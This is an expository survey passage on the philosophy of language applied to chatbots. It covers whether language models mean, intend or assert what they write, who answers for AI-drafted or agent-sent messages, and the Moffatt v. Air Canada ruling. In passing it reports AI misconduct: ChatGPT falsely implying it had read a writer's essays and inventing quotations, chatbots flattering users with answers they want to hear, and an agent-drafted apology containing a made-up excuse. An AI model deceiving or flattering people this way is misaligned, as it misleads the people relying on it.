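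Ostertag also refers readers to Lisa Titus, who argued in a 2024 article against basing claims of semantic understanding on statistics about how words occur. Understanding a sentence requires more than producing a meaningful one. Someone could accept that ChatGPT does not understand the word "bat" and still think that its sentence about bats is true. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* likewise holds that a model's lack of understanding does not settle whether its words refer.

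In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp uses the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between "subjectivist" and "consumerist" semantics. In subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them. In consumerist semantics, speakers use words that already have a meaning in their language. Pepp thinks that human language involves both kinds of meaning and that a language model's text has only the consumerist kind. On this view, the sceptics have noticed a real difference between human writing and chatbot text, but are wrong to conclude that the chatbot text's meaning is an illusion.

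Others think the dispute depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton imagines somebody who absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no thought of telling anyone. On a strict reading of Grice the note means nothing, yet a passer-by can read it and fetch an umbrella. Leighton proposes that we require intentions only when they help to explain something, such as irony or moral responsibility, and argues that they are not needed to explain how people use chatbot text to find things out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that the "stochastic parrot" argument works only on a particular conception of meaning, drawn from Grice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), published a month after Stone and Stojnić's paper, treats whether models understand as secondary to where meaning arises when people use them.

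Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply to Leighton that they never denied that people can find things out from chatbots, only that the text says those things. This disagreement leads the two sides to describe some readers differently. Suppose a boy who plays cricket asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, reads that a bat can, and thinks of the bat in his hallway. According to Stone and Stojnić, he has misread an English sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that such a reading is not strictly a misunderstanding, because the chatbot had no intention for him to misunderstand. They would call it a poor choice of reading for somebody who wants to learn about mammals. On either view, his teacher could correct him by reminding him what he had asked.

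## Whether language models themselves intend to communicate

Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone produces a true English sentence without telling anybody anything. Williams and Bayne (2024) use this example in *Chatting with Bots* to show that stating something takes more than producing a sentence one understands. Similarly, a language model such as Claude may mean nothing by "Madrid is the capital of Spain", even if the sentence has its ordinary meaning.

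On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something if she intends to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that very intention. For a chatbot that answers a question, this would involve four things:

- a goal that concerns the reader, such as getting him to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain;
- a choice of words that depends on what the words say;
- some representation of what the reader believes or wants to know;
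- an intention that the reader should recognise the goal and treat it as a reason to believe the answer.

Someone can have some of these without the rest, as the person who plants the handkerchief in Grice's murder example does.

### The Whole Hog Thesis

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can answer the question without testing each part. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans". They hold that it makes assertions, gives commands, knows, believes and wants things, and makes plans and acts on them. They leave consciousness aside, partly because they doubt the word refers to a single thing.

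Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that it was Gareth Evans, it admits the mistake and corrects it. From there they make a series of inferences. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows something about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They think it would take strong evidence to overturn these links, though they don't claim that the links hold by definition.

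They point out that this is how we learn about other people's minds, since nobody examines a friend's neurons before concluding that she answered a question. They also reject two common reasons for dismissing chatbots. The first is that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". They reply that a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it isn't *just* linen and cotton, because it has value. The second is that chatbots make strange mistakes, but small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

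These are good replies to bad arguments, but the first premise is still doubtful. A departure board answers a traveller's question about platforms, and a calculator gives the answer to a sum, yet neither intends anything. If ChatGPT answers questions only in that sense, nothing follows about its intentions. If "answer" implies a deliberate act, we can't tell from the conversation alone that ChatGPT has answered. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this, and argue that people who say ChatGPT understands them are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. But sincere observers can be wrong. For much of Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT about her essays, an onlooker would have said it was reading them, though it had not opened any of them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT lied to her, which also takes a mind. The example is therefore a reason to distrust first impressions, but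 it doesn't refute their thesis.

The inferences also work in reverse, because if answering requires intentions, evidence that ChatGPT has none is evidence that it doesn't really answer. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT, or exactly what Grice got wrong about communication.

### Intentions as an explanation of behaviour

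Interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald used to explain how a model could give Robespierre a new name, gives a more definite test. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, whatever is inside it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

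One doubt is whether a system that only produces text can act in enough ways to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text would still have them. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been the responder. A later version did not change its offers, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer.

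Coding agents are a stronger case for intentions. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they are trying to do. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences rather than a coherent set of desires.

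The first two matter less for communication than for having a mind like ours. A messenger who tells you what her employer asked her to tell you still intends you to believe it, and so does a man with severe amnesia who tells you the time. Some agents also have memory modules now. The third is more serious. A related problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the greatest threat to the view, is that a slight change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. If a chatbot tells you one thing and then the opposite when you rephrase the question, it is hard to explain both replies by something it wants you to believe.

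Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a language model might have goals. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so that the agent playing chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poem from Monday's conversation. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe in order to achieve it. On the second view the model still has intentions, but if it only wants to please you, it has no particular wish for you to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

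### What training rewards

Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions because of how developers build them. They focus mainly on the reward model, a model of raters' preferences that developers use to score a chatbot's replies during training.

A person who means something wants to convey a particular proposition. A reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently score texts that convey one proposition higher than texts that convey another. It might instead give higher scores to texts that contain certain words. Suppose a user asks, "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney? I think it's Sydney." A chatbot whose training rewarded the word "yes" might reply, "Yes, it's Canberra."

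Stone and Stojnić also draw on Michael Bratman's theory of intention. On this theory, someone who forms an intention commits to it and stops considering conflicting options, even better ones. A system that always looks for the highest-scoring reply need not commit to anything. The scores also reflect what raters in general preferred, not what the present reader thinks, and raters may prefer a reply for many reasons besides being convinced by it. Grice's condition is even harder to apply, because it is unclear what it would mean for a scoring system to require that readers be convinced by recognising an intention. In Stone and Stojnić's view, newer features such as retrieved documents and step-by-step "thinking" don't help, because they constrain the output but the system still selects it using the same preferences.

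However, this is mostly a description of training. A chatbot normally runs without its reward model, and what it writes depends on the internal states that training produced. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict text can do nothing except predict text. It would be the same mistake to infer that a model trained to get high ratings can do nothing except seek them. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people tell each other the time without thinking about descendants. Stone and Stojnić have shown that training does not guarantee communicative intentions. Researchers have to study the trained model itself to find out whether it has anything like them.

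### Goals and plans

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for goals that doesn't depend on a model's descriptions of itself. It treats an outcome as intended if the system behaves differently once that outcome is already certain. For example, a man shouting to wake you will stop when he learns that you are awake.

In one example, a user tells GPT-4 that he thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on the way, it tells him to chew a regular-strength aspirin unless he is allergic. The conclusion is that GPT-4 intended its first reply to bring an ambulance. In another example, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". When she asks what to have for breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit and asks her to guess. If she has already mentioned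 bananas, it just agrees that a banana would be a great choice.

A first-aider has learned how people reply to someone who is waiting for an ambulance, and we still think she wants to help. That GPT-4 has learned this too doesn't by itself show that it lacks goals. The examples are better evidence for goals than a single helpful reply would be, though they illustrate a method and don't show how often models behave this way. They also show less than Grice requires, because GPT-4's goals were to get an ambulance to come and to get the user to say a word, and one can pursue either without wanting anybody to believe anything.

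Researchers have also found evidence of planning inside models. In 2025, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, and then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

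This is evidence against the idea that a model never plans beyond the next word. It even resembles Bratman's kind of commitment, since the model chose an ending and then wrote a line that led up to it. But it chose a word, and planning to end a line with "rabbit" is different from planning to tell somebody something about rabbits.

Williams and Bayne's third kind of evidence comes from Eric Todd and colleagues, who in 2023 found internal states in language models that correspond to tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By changing these "function vectors", they could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne think such states may play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. But a state that means roughly "name the capital" does not specify which capital to name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would therefore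 not consider it enough, because they think speakers also need specific intentions, for example to settle which kind of bat they mean.

### Words chosen for what they say

A speaker who means that Madrid is the capital of Spain chooses "Madrid" because of what it stands for. To find out whether a model does anything similar, researchers have to test whether it represents the relevant fact and whether that representation affects what it writes. Millière and Buckner illustrate the two steps with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", not "is". Researchers first train a separate program, called a probe, to read from the model's internal states whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model might not be using it. They then remove the information and check whether the model starts making agreement errors,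 as it did in a 2022 study.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes of the model's internal state could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the model's internal record of a square, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules of thumb instead of one consistent picture of the board. Even so, its choice of move depends on an internal state that corresponds to the board position, not only on which moves usually follow one another.

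Statements about the world are harder to test than board positions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal states of two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. They could make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting the states along these directions. Choosing words partly according to whether they would be true is close to what Grice's account requires. But Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier probes for truth did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. Those probes had probably learned to detect some feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

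Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model writes. They judge that existing methods do not yet show that any state meets this standard. Researchers also can't simply read a model's beliefs from the "reasoning" that newer models write before they answer. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the logic of this text had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct.

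Another view is that a model represents somebody else's intentions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that to predict how a text will continue, a model infers what sort of person probably wrote it and what that person was trying to communicate. These representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence her words. This would explain how models can write purposefully. But an intention can shape a text without being the writer's own, as when a novelist writes a letter in which a character begs for money.

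Whether the comparison with a novelist counts against models depends on whether anything in the model corresponds to the novelist. A novelist has aims of her own, such as finishing the chapter. If a model has only the aims of the character it is continuing, an interpretationist could say that the character's intentions are real enough, while a follower of Grice could say that nobody is there to have them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that models produce words by using a mapping from their internal states to the world, and that their words are therefore about things. Even if this is right, the model may not be using the mapping intentionally.

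### What the reader believes

To test whether children understand other people's beliefs, psychologists use stories in which somebody is mistaken. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Someone who understands beliefs will predict that Sam expects chocolate. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave eleven language models 40 tasks of this kind, each with several control versions. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

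Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, then changed the details. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate, although Sam could see the popcorn. According to Millière and Buckner, the best models now match people on many such tests, but trivial changes to a familiar problem can still sharply reduce their performance. This kind of failure is good evidence that a model relied on the story's familiar pattern. It is weaker evidence about later, much more capable models, and people can also fall for trick questions.

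Even a model that always predicted Sam's beliefs correctly might not use what it represented about its own reader when choosing its words. Stone and Stojnić note that researchers disagree most about whether models can make such inferences in natural conversation, where a system must track what somebody knows as the exchange goes on. Researchers could test this with the method from the ambulance example, changing only what the reader knows and checking whether the explanation changes to match. GPT-4's advice did change when the user revealed that help was coming, but in that case the situation had changed as well as the user's beliefs about it.

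Williams and Bayne think the usual standard, that speakers must work out what their listeners believe in order to mean something, may be too high. People can reason carefully about one another's beliefs, but in conversation they often rely on shortcuts. If ordinary speakers can mean things without such reasoning, it would be unfair to require it of a model.

### Wanting to be recognised

Grice's last requirement is the hardest to find evidence for. None of the experiments on aspirin, rhymes, board games or popcorn tests whether a model aims to convince its reader by letting him see that it is trying to tell him something. GPT-4's banana riddle comes closest. GPT-4 lets the user see that there is a word to guess but hides that the riddle is meant to make her say it. Schiffer's Alice similarly wants Bob to notice part of her plan for getting him out of the room and to miss the rest.

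A sceptic can say that a chatbot, however clever, means nothing without an intention to communicate. But Grice did not require explicit planning, and training may have given chatbots a general disposition to present some sentences as information and to expect readers to take them that way. Whether that disposition amounts to an intention depends partly on whether an intention has to be a separate state or can be a pattern in what a system does. Nobody has yet found such a separate state in a chatbot. If a pattern can count, it may be enough that a chatbot reliably marks its jokes as jokes and its answers as answers, and clears up misunderstandings about which is which.

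Toddlers raise the same difficulty. Williams and Bayne imagine a parent who asks, "What did you do today?" and gets the reply "Zoo!" Children under three may not be able to think about other people's beliefs in the way Grice's account requires. If we are sure that the child has still told her parent about the zoo, we have a reason to think that the account requires too much.

### Can a chatbot assert anything?

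Philosophers have also asked whether models can assert things, that is, state that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes normative accounts, on which norms are essential to asserting, from descriptive accounts. On a normative account, a speaker could satisfy all of Grice's conditions and still not assert anything, because she does not stand in the right relation to the norms.

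Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so being informative is arguably part of what their output is for. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes, since people worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact but not when it writes a false sentence in a short story they asked for. Finally, chatbots behave much like people who have asserted something. They explain and defend what they have said, mostly avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it when someone shows it is wrong.

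The main objection on the other side is that a speaker must be able to have beliefs in order to assert anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion is tied to deciding to say something that "does or does not mirror what you believe". This view allows for liars, who assert things they don't believe. Williams and Bayne also cite a 2024 paper by Reto Gubelmann, who denies that language models can perform speech acts on the grounds that they lack intentions and interests of their own.

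An experiment published in October 2026 examined how models connect assertion with belief. It used a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, yet it would be absurd to assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) considers a speaker called Robin, who can say any of four things in each of twelve situations. From the models' answers, the researchers worked out which remarks the models treated as open to Robin, and compared the results with four possible speakers:

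- one who may say anything true;
- one who is also free of this rule when she is not asserting, for example when she reads aloud, teases or misspeaks;
- one who, in addition, asserts only what her evidence justifies;
- one who, in addition, asserts only what she believes.

The best fit was a speaker who asserts only what she believes, so the models have learned a norm that many philosophers accept. But they applied it to Robin, and a model can know a norm without following it. The experiment does not show that a model follows the norm when it answers a question itself, or that it has the beliefs it would need to do so.

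Other accounts rely on commitment rather than belief. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to justifying it if challenged. Chatbots readily produce justifications, but Schlangen (2025) holds that a commitment which "cannot have consequences when broken" is not a commitment. The consequences may be as small as annoying someone. After Guinzburg caught ChatGPT inventing quotations, it wrote that it owed her an honest response, but it is hard to see what consequences it would have faced for not giving one.

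In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but they conclude that such a model still fails the second.

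Williams and Bayne say that a sanction, on this account, requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that criticism is bad for it. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it.

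This is a strong objection if assertion depends on the speaker's interests. But it would be strange if a man who had stopped caring what anyone thought of him could no longer assert that the house was on fire. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he still has interests, and that people can still punish him. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses a different standard, taken from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this standard, a communicative agent must be able to reflect on the norms it follows and change its conduct accordingly, whereas a chatbot only adapts to what users type.

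Williams and Bayne themselves call chatbots "proto-asserters". When a baby manages a few hesitant steps, she is on the way to walking, and it would be pointless to argue about whether she can walk yet. Similarly, a toddler who says "Dino!" at a picture has some of what it takes to make an assertion but lacks the rest. A chatbot also has some of what it takes, but not the same parts. It may understand many concepts better than a toddler does, and it comes closer to following the norms of assertion, but Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are nearer to full assertion overall.

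Green and the philosopher Jan Michel object that nobody can partly promise, assert or bet. They are right that a bet is either on or off, but the ability to bet can develop gradually, as in a child who stakes her marbles without quite accepting that she may lose them. The thermometer is a harder case, because it meets two of the three conditions for sanctions and so might also count as a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne can reply that it does nothing else that speakers do, such as ask questions or defend its readings, but they then have to explain how many such features are enough.

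*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of their dealings with chatbots without attributing speech acts to them, so denying that chatbots really speak leaves us without words for what they do. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that present models assert anything, because they are not cooperative speakers, but it doubts that definitions can settle much. If assertion requires intentions by definition, we can call what a chatbot does "quasi-assertion" and then ask whether people learn from it differently than they learn from assertion. Passengers learn about a gate change from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, but someone who receives the message "Thinking of you today" learns much less from it if nobody was thinking of them.

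## Who is speaking when no person wrote the message

A person who sends a chatbot's words may mean a great deal by them, even if the chatbot means nothing. On Grice's account, someone can wish a friend a happy birthday as sincerely with a chatbot's draft as with a card from a shop. But a draft is not quite like a card, because some people rewrite every line before sending it, while others let a software agent send messages they never see.

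### A printed card and a chatbot draft

Both let a sender use words she did not compose. They differ in ways that the recipient may care about:

| | Printed card | Chatbot draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed the words | a copywriter | no person |
| Can the recipient see that the sender didn't? | yes, the words are in print | usually not |
| How personal the details are | at most a relationship, such as "nephew" | as personal as what the sender types in or the program finds in her files |
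| What the sender chooses | one finished card from a rack | a request, then whether to keep, change or reject the result |

The lack of a copywriter matters less than one might expect, because the recipient never knew the copywriter and the copywriter never thought about him. The copywriter did ensure that at least one person had considered the line and found it fit to send. But a sender who reads a draft carefully before signing it does that too, and she knows the recipient.

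It matters more whether the recipient can see where the words came from. A husband who gives a Hallmark card isn't pretending he wrote the verse. But a chatbot's draft goes out from the sender's email account and looks like everything else she writes, so the recipient will assume she wrote it unless she says otherwise. She may not intend this, and nobody would care in a message about parking. But some sentences make claims about how they were written. "I've been struggling all week to find the right words" is false if a chatbot produced the words in three seconds, even if the sender really is sorry.

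Unlike the printed verse in a greeting card, an AI-drafted message can mention that the recipient's dog died on Tuesday. If the sender typed in that detail, it is still evidence that she remembered. If the program took it from her inbox, the message may include details about the recipient's week that the sender doesn't know.

The card buyers whom West interviewed might look at twenty cards before choosing one. A chatbot user can ask for twenty drafts, and some writing software offers about a dozen possible next sentences at every step. A writer who makes ten such choices picks one of 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible paths. She has done far more choosing than any card buyer, although she has composed nothing. But she can also type five words and send whatever comes back. A card buyer has to make some effort, even if only to buy the card, so we learn much less about how much trouble someone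 took from knowing that she used a chatbot than from knowing that she bought a card.

### What the sender does with the draft

A sender who rewrites a draft is its principal, and she is also the author of any sentences she wrote herself. Readers can find it hard to tell which sentences those are. In 2025 Buck, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, published a post that he had produced with Claude and then edited heavily. A commenter on TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the same forum, worried about the personal remarks in Buck's post, including one that he had spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager and that it had been great. The commenter then found that Buck had also posted his original draft, which contained that remark word for word.

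The draft was good evidence that the remark was honest, but the remark's honesty didn't depend on the draft. If Claude had guessed the memory and Buck had recognised it as correct when he read it, Buck would still have been telling his readers the truth.

Other senders read the draft and approve it without changes. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed students a message of support that ChatGPT had drafted. A line at the bottom of the email credited ChatGPT. Many people were upset, and the university apologised. But Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, points out that the message was not insincere and its wording was unobjectionable.

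The administrators were the email's principals, since they spoke for the university. They presumably wanted students to believe that the university cared about their safety, and to believe it because the university said so. That is enough for speaker meaning, so if the email was a mistake, it was for some other reason.

A person can also approve a request without approving its wording. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots, the company's personal agents, which can work on a task without waiting for instructions. In one example, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once she approves. She may approve the request without seeing the email that makes it. In that case, she means that she wants her $300 back, but she doesn't mean each sentence the dot uses to ask for it.

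The same is true of someone who sends a draft unread. Suppose Anna missed her brother's birthday dinner, asks a chatbot for an apology and sends the result without reading it. It includes "I got stuck at the office", which the program made up. Anna means that she is sorry, because she asked for an apology. She doesn't mean that she got stuck at the office, just as the boyfriend who grabbed a card at the till didn't mean its tender verse. Her brother can still blame her for the false excuse, because she is the principal of the whole message even though she meant only part of it. She hasn't exactly lied, but it will feel much the same to him when he finds out.

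Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new submissions because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a program and sent in whatever it produced. A fiction writer doesn't claim that the sentences in her story are true, but by submitting it she does claim that the story is her own. For the people who sent in a program's output, that claim was false.

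### Messages that nobody sent

In the remaining case, an agent writes and sends a message by itself. Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can send emails and make purchases unprompted, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Muse, a competing agent from Meta, can also send emails by itself, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*.

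OpenAI describes a dot as "an extension of you" (quoted in Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). Whether this is true of a particular email depends on what the user has told the dot to do. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give their dots goals and define what the dots may do alone. In several of the company's examples, the dot stops short of acting alone. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved it.

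In the birthday example, the friend's agent sends him "Thinking of you today. Happy birthday." What she means by it depends on what she told the agent to do. If she told it to greet everyone in her address book on their birthdays, she is the principal, like the executive with a standing order for get-well cards, and she does wish him a happy birthday. If she told it only to help her keep up with people, the greeting serves her purpose, but she never decided to greet him or anyone else. If she only connected her email and calendar, she is the principal in name only, like the executive who never heard about the illness, and she meant nothing by the greeting. The message doesn't make it true in any of these cases that she was thinking of him.

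Practical messages cause less difficulty. "Does Thursday at three suit you?" works if the friend turns up on Thursday at three, whether or not she knew that the agent had asked. The sender's address also makes a difference. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy her Dot into a conversation and have it find a time for a meeting. The recipient can then see that he is dealing with something like a secretary. He won't take "I" to mean the user, and he can ask whether she has seen what he wrote.

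American lawyers may soon need to draw similar distinctions. Some argue that free speech law protects what people express but not what a machine generates. An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, suggests that if courts accept this, protection may depend on whether a person created, selected, edited or adopted the words. Adopting them means knowingly presenting them as one's own. Buck and the Vanderbilt administrators would meet that standard. Anna presented her apology as her own, but it is doubtful that she knowingly adopted a sentence she had never seen. The friend who only connected her accounts adopted nothing. But the birthday line would look the same in every case, and the Lawfare article notes that ordinary text rarely reveals how someone produced it.

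### Information

Whether a message needs an author or a principal depends on what the recipient wants from it. When he only wants information, it needs neither, because the message is useful to him if it is true and he has good reason to rely on it.

A reader of TsviBT's essay compares two texts that someone might post on LessWrong. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a mathematical conjecture, which anyone can check. The other is a collection of Vietnam War veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a language model had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, but the collection would be worthless.

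In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea makes a similar point about legal citations. A lawyer named Lee cited a decision, *Matter of Bourguignon*, that a language model had invented. The citation purported to refer to a real case, and anyone with a legal database could find out that it did not. So a model's sentence can succeed or fail at referring to something real even if nobody is answerable for it. A model without tools cannot check for itself, but one connected to a case database can catch such errors. On this view, we should trust statements from models or people only as far as something in the world can correct them.

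Most readers cannot check what they read, so they need some other reason to believe it. One reason is the program's good record of accuracy, and another is a person who vouches for the statement. Lee was responsible for her citation because a lawyer who files a brief is supposed to have found and read the court opinions it cites.

### Testimony

TsviBT's essay argues that chatbot text cannot be testimony, and that someone who publishes it as if a person had written it is "making me interact with nothing". TsviBT writes that readers respond to the person as well as the text. They want to know what she believes and why, and how she would answer a question. This answers the objection that if two people reach the same words in different ways, the difference doesn't seem to matter, since the reader has only the words.

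Much of the argument concerns trust. We can't verify most of what other people tell us, such as expert opinions and stories about their own lives, so we have to defer to one another. To make this safe, we expect people to stake some of their reputation on what they assert, and we remember who has been right about mathematics and who gives good advice about feelings. Someone who publishes a false claim and then explains that it was only chatbot text is trying to escape the responsibility she took on by publishing it.

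We also need to know where a claim came from. Suppose David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them, David has one witness, not two. If he could question them, he would find this out. A chatbot's summary blends many unnamed sources, so a reader may mistake one person's error for a consensus.

TsviBT's last argument is that the way someone words a thought shows how she is thinking, and even a clumsy attempt can tell a reader what she was trying to say. A chatbot's smooth draft hides this. TsviBT would rather see the prompt, and argues that people shouldn't post a chatbot's text if it contains something surprising that they haven't checked. If they have checked it thoroughly, TsviBT thinks they can write something better themselves, and if it contains nothing surprising, they have no reason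 to post it.

This leaves out people who have investigated a subject thoroughly but write badly or are writing in their third language. The prompt is also not always a good substitute for the text. One commenter points out that when a text comes from a long exchange with a model, a reader who has only the prompt can't reconstruct the exchange.

Other commenters dispute the claim that no mind is behind the text. One described watching GPT-5 write code and correct its own mistakes. TsviBT replied that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar or for the fact that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper ones that create new concepts. The essay's statement that a model won't run experiments or gain new information as it works is certainly out of date, now that an agent can return to the same task day after day.

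But the argument about trust doesn't depend on whether models have minds. Another commenter thinks it would be nearly as bad to have a human ghostwriter, who undoubtedly has a mind, expand a rough draft and to pass the result off as one's own. Ghostwriters were never much of a problem because they cost far more than a few seconds of a chatbot's time. According to another comment, models may be minds and their text may even be testimony, but it still isn't the sender's own testimony.

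The ghostwriter comparison also shows that testimony needs a principal who has her own grounds for what she says, but doesn't need an author. In many legal systems, a lawyer drafts a witness's written statement. The witness reads it, corrects it and signs it, and the other side can then cross-examine her. The testimony is hers even if most of the words are the lawyer's, because she was there and is accountable for what she signed. It would also be hers if a chatbot drafted the statement and she checked it just as carefully.

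TsviBT comes close to conceding this, accepting that someone can make a text more reliable just by thinking about it, provided she would change whatever she found wrong. TsviBT expects that anyone who honestly does this with a chatbot's draft will change a lot of it.

Authorship matters when the wording itself is the evidence. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands the French Revolution learns little from a perfect essay that the student agrees with but didn't write.

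Defenders of AI writing say readers should judge a text by its quality. They add that people who hunt for signs of a chatbot accuse innocent writers, and that most of the supposed signs are habits models picked up from human prose. This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss a true and useful article because of its punctuation. It is less convincing for testimony, because readers often have to decide whether to trust the writer before they can tell whether the account is true. Some readers also comment to help the writer, which wastes their time if the writer didn't do the thinking.

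### Commitment

A promise or an offer has value because somebody has to keep it. The best-known case about a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While looking for flights from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

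Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay the difference between the two fares, $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

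Rivers based his decision on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he did not need to find that it had promised anything. He had no information about what kind of program the chatbot was. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the reply in advance. On Rivers's reasoning this makes no difference, because the airline is the principal of the words on its website even if nobody there meant them. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent, and National Magazine's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?* expresses doubt that a small-claims court will set the rules on this subject.

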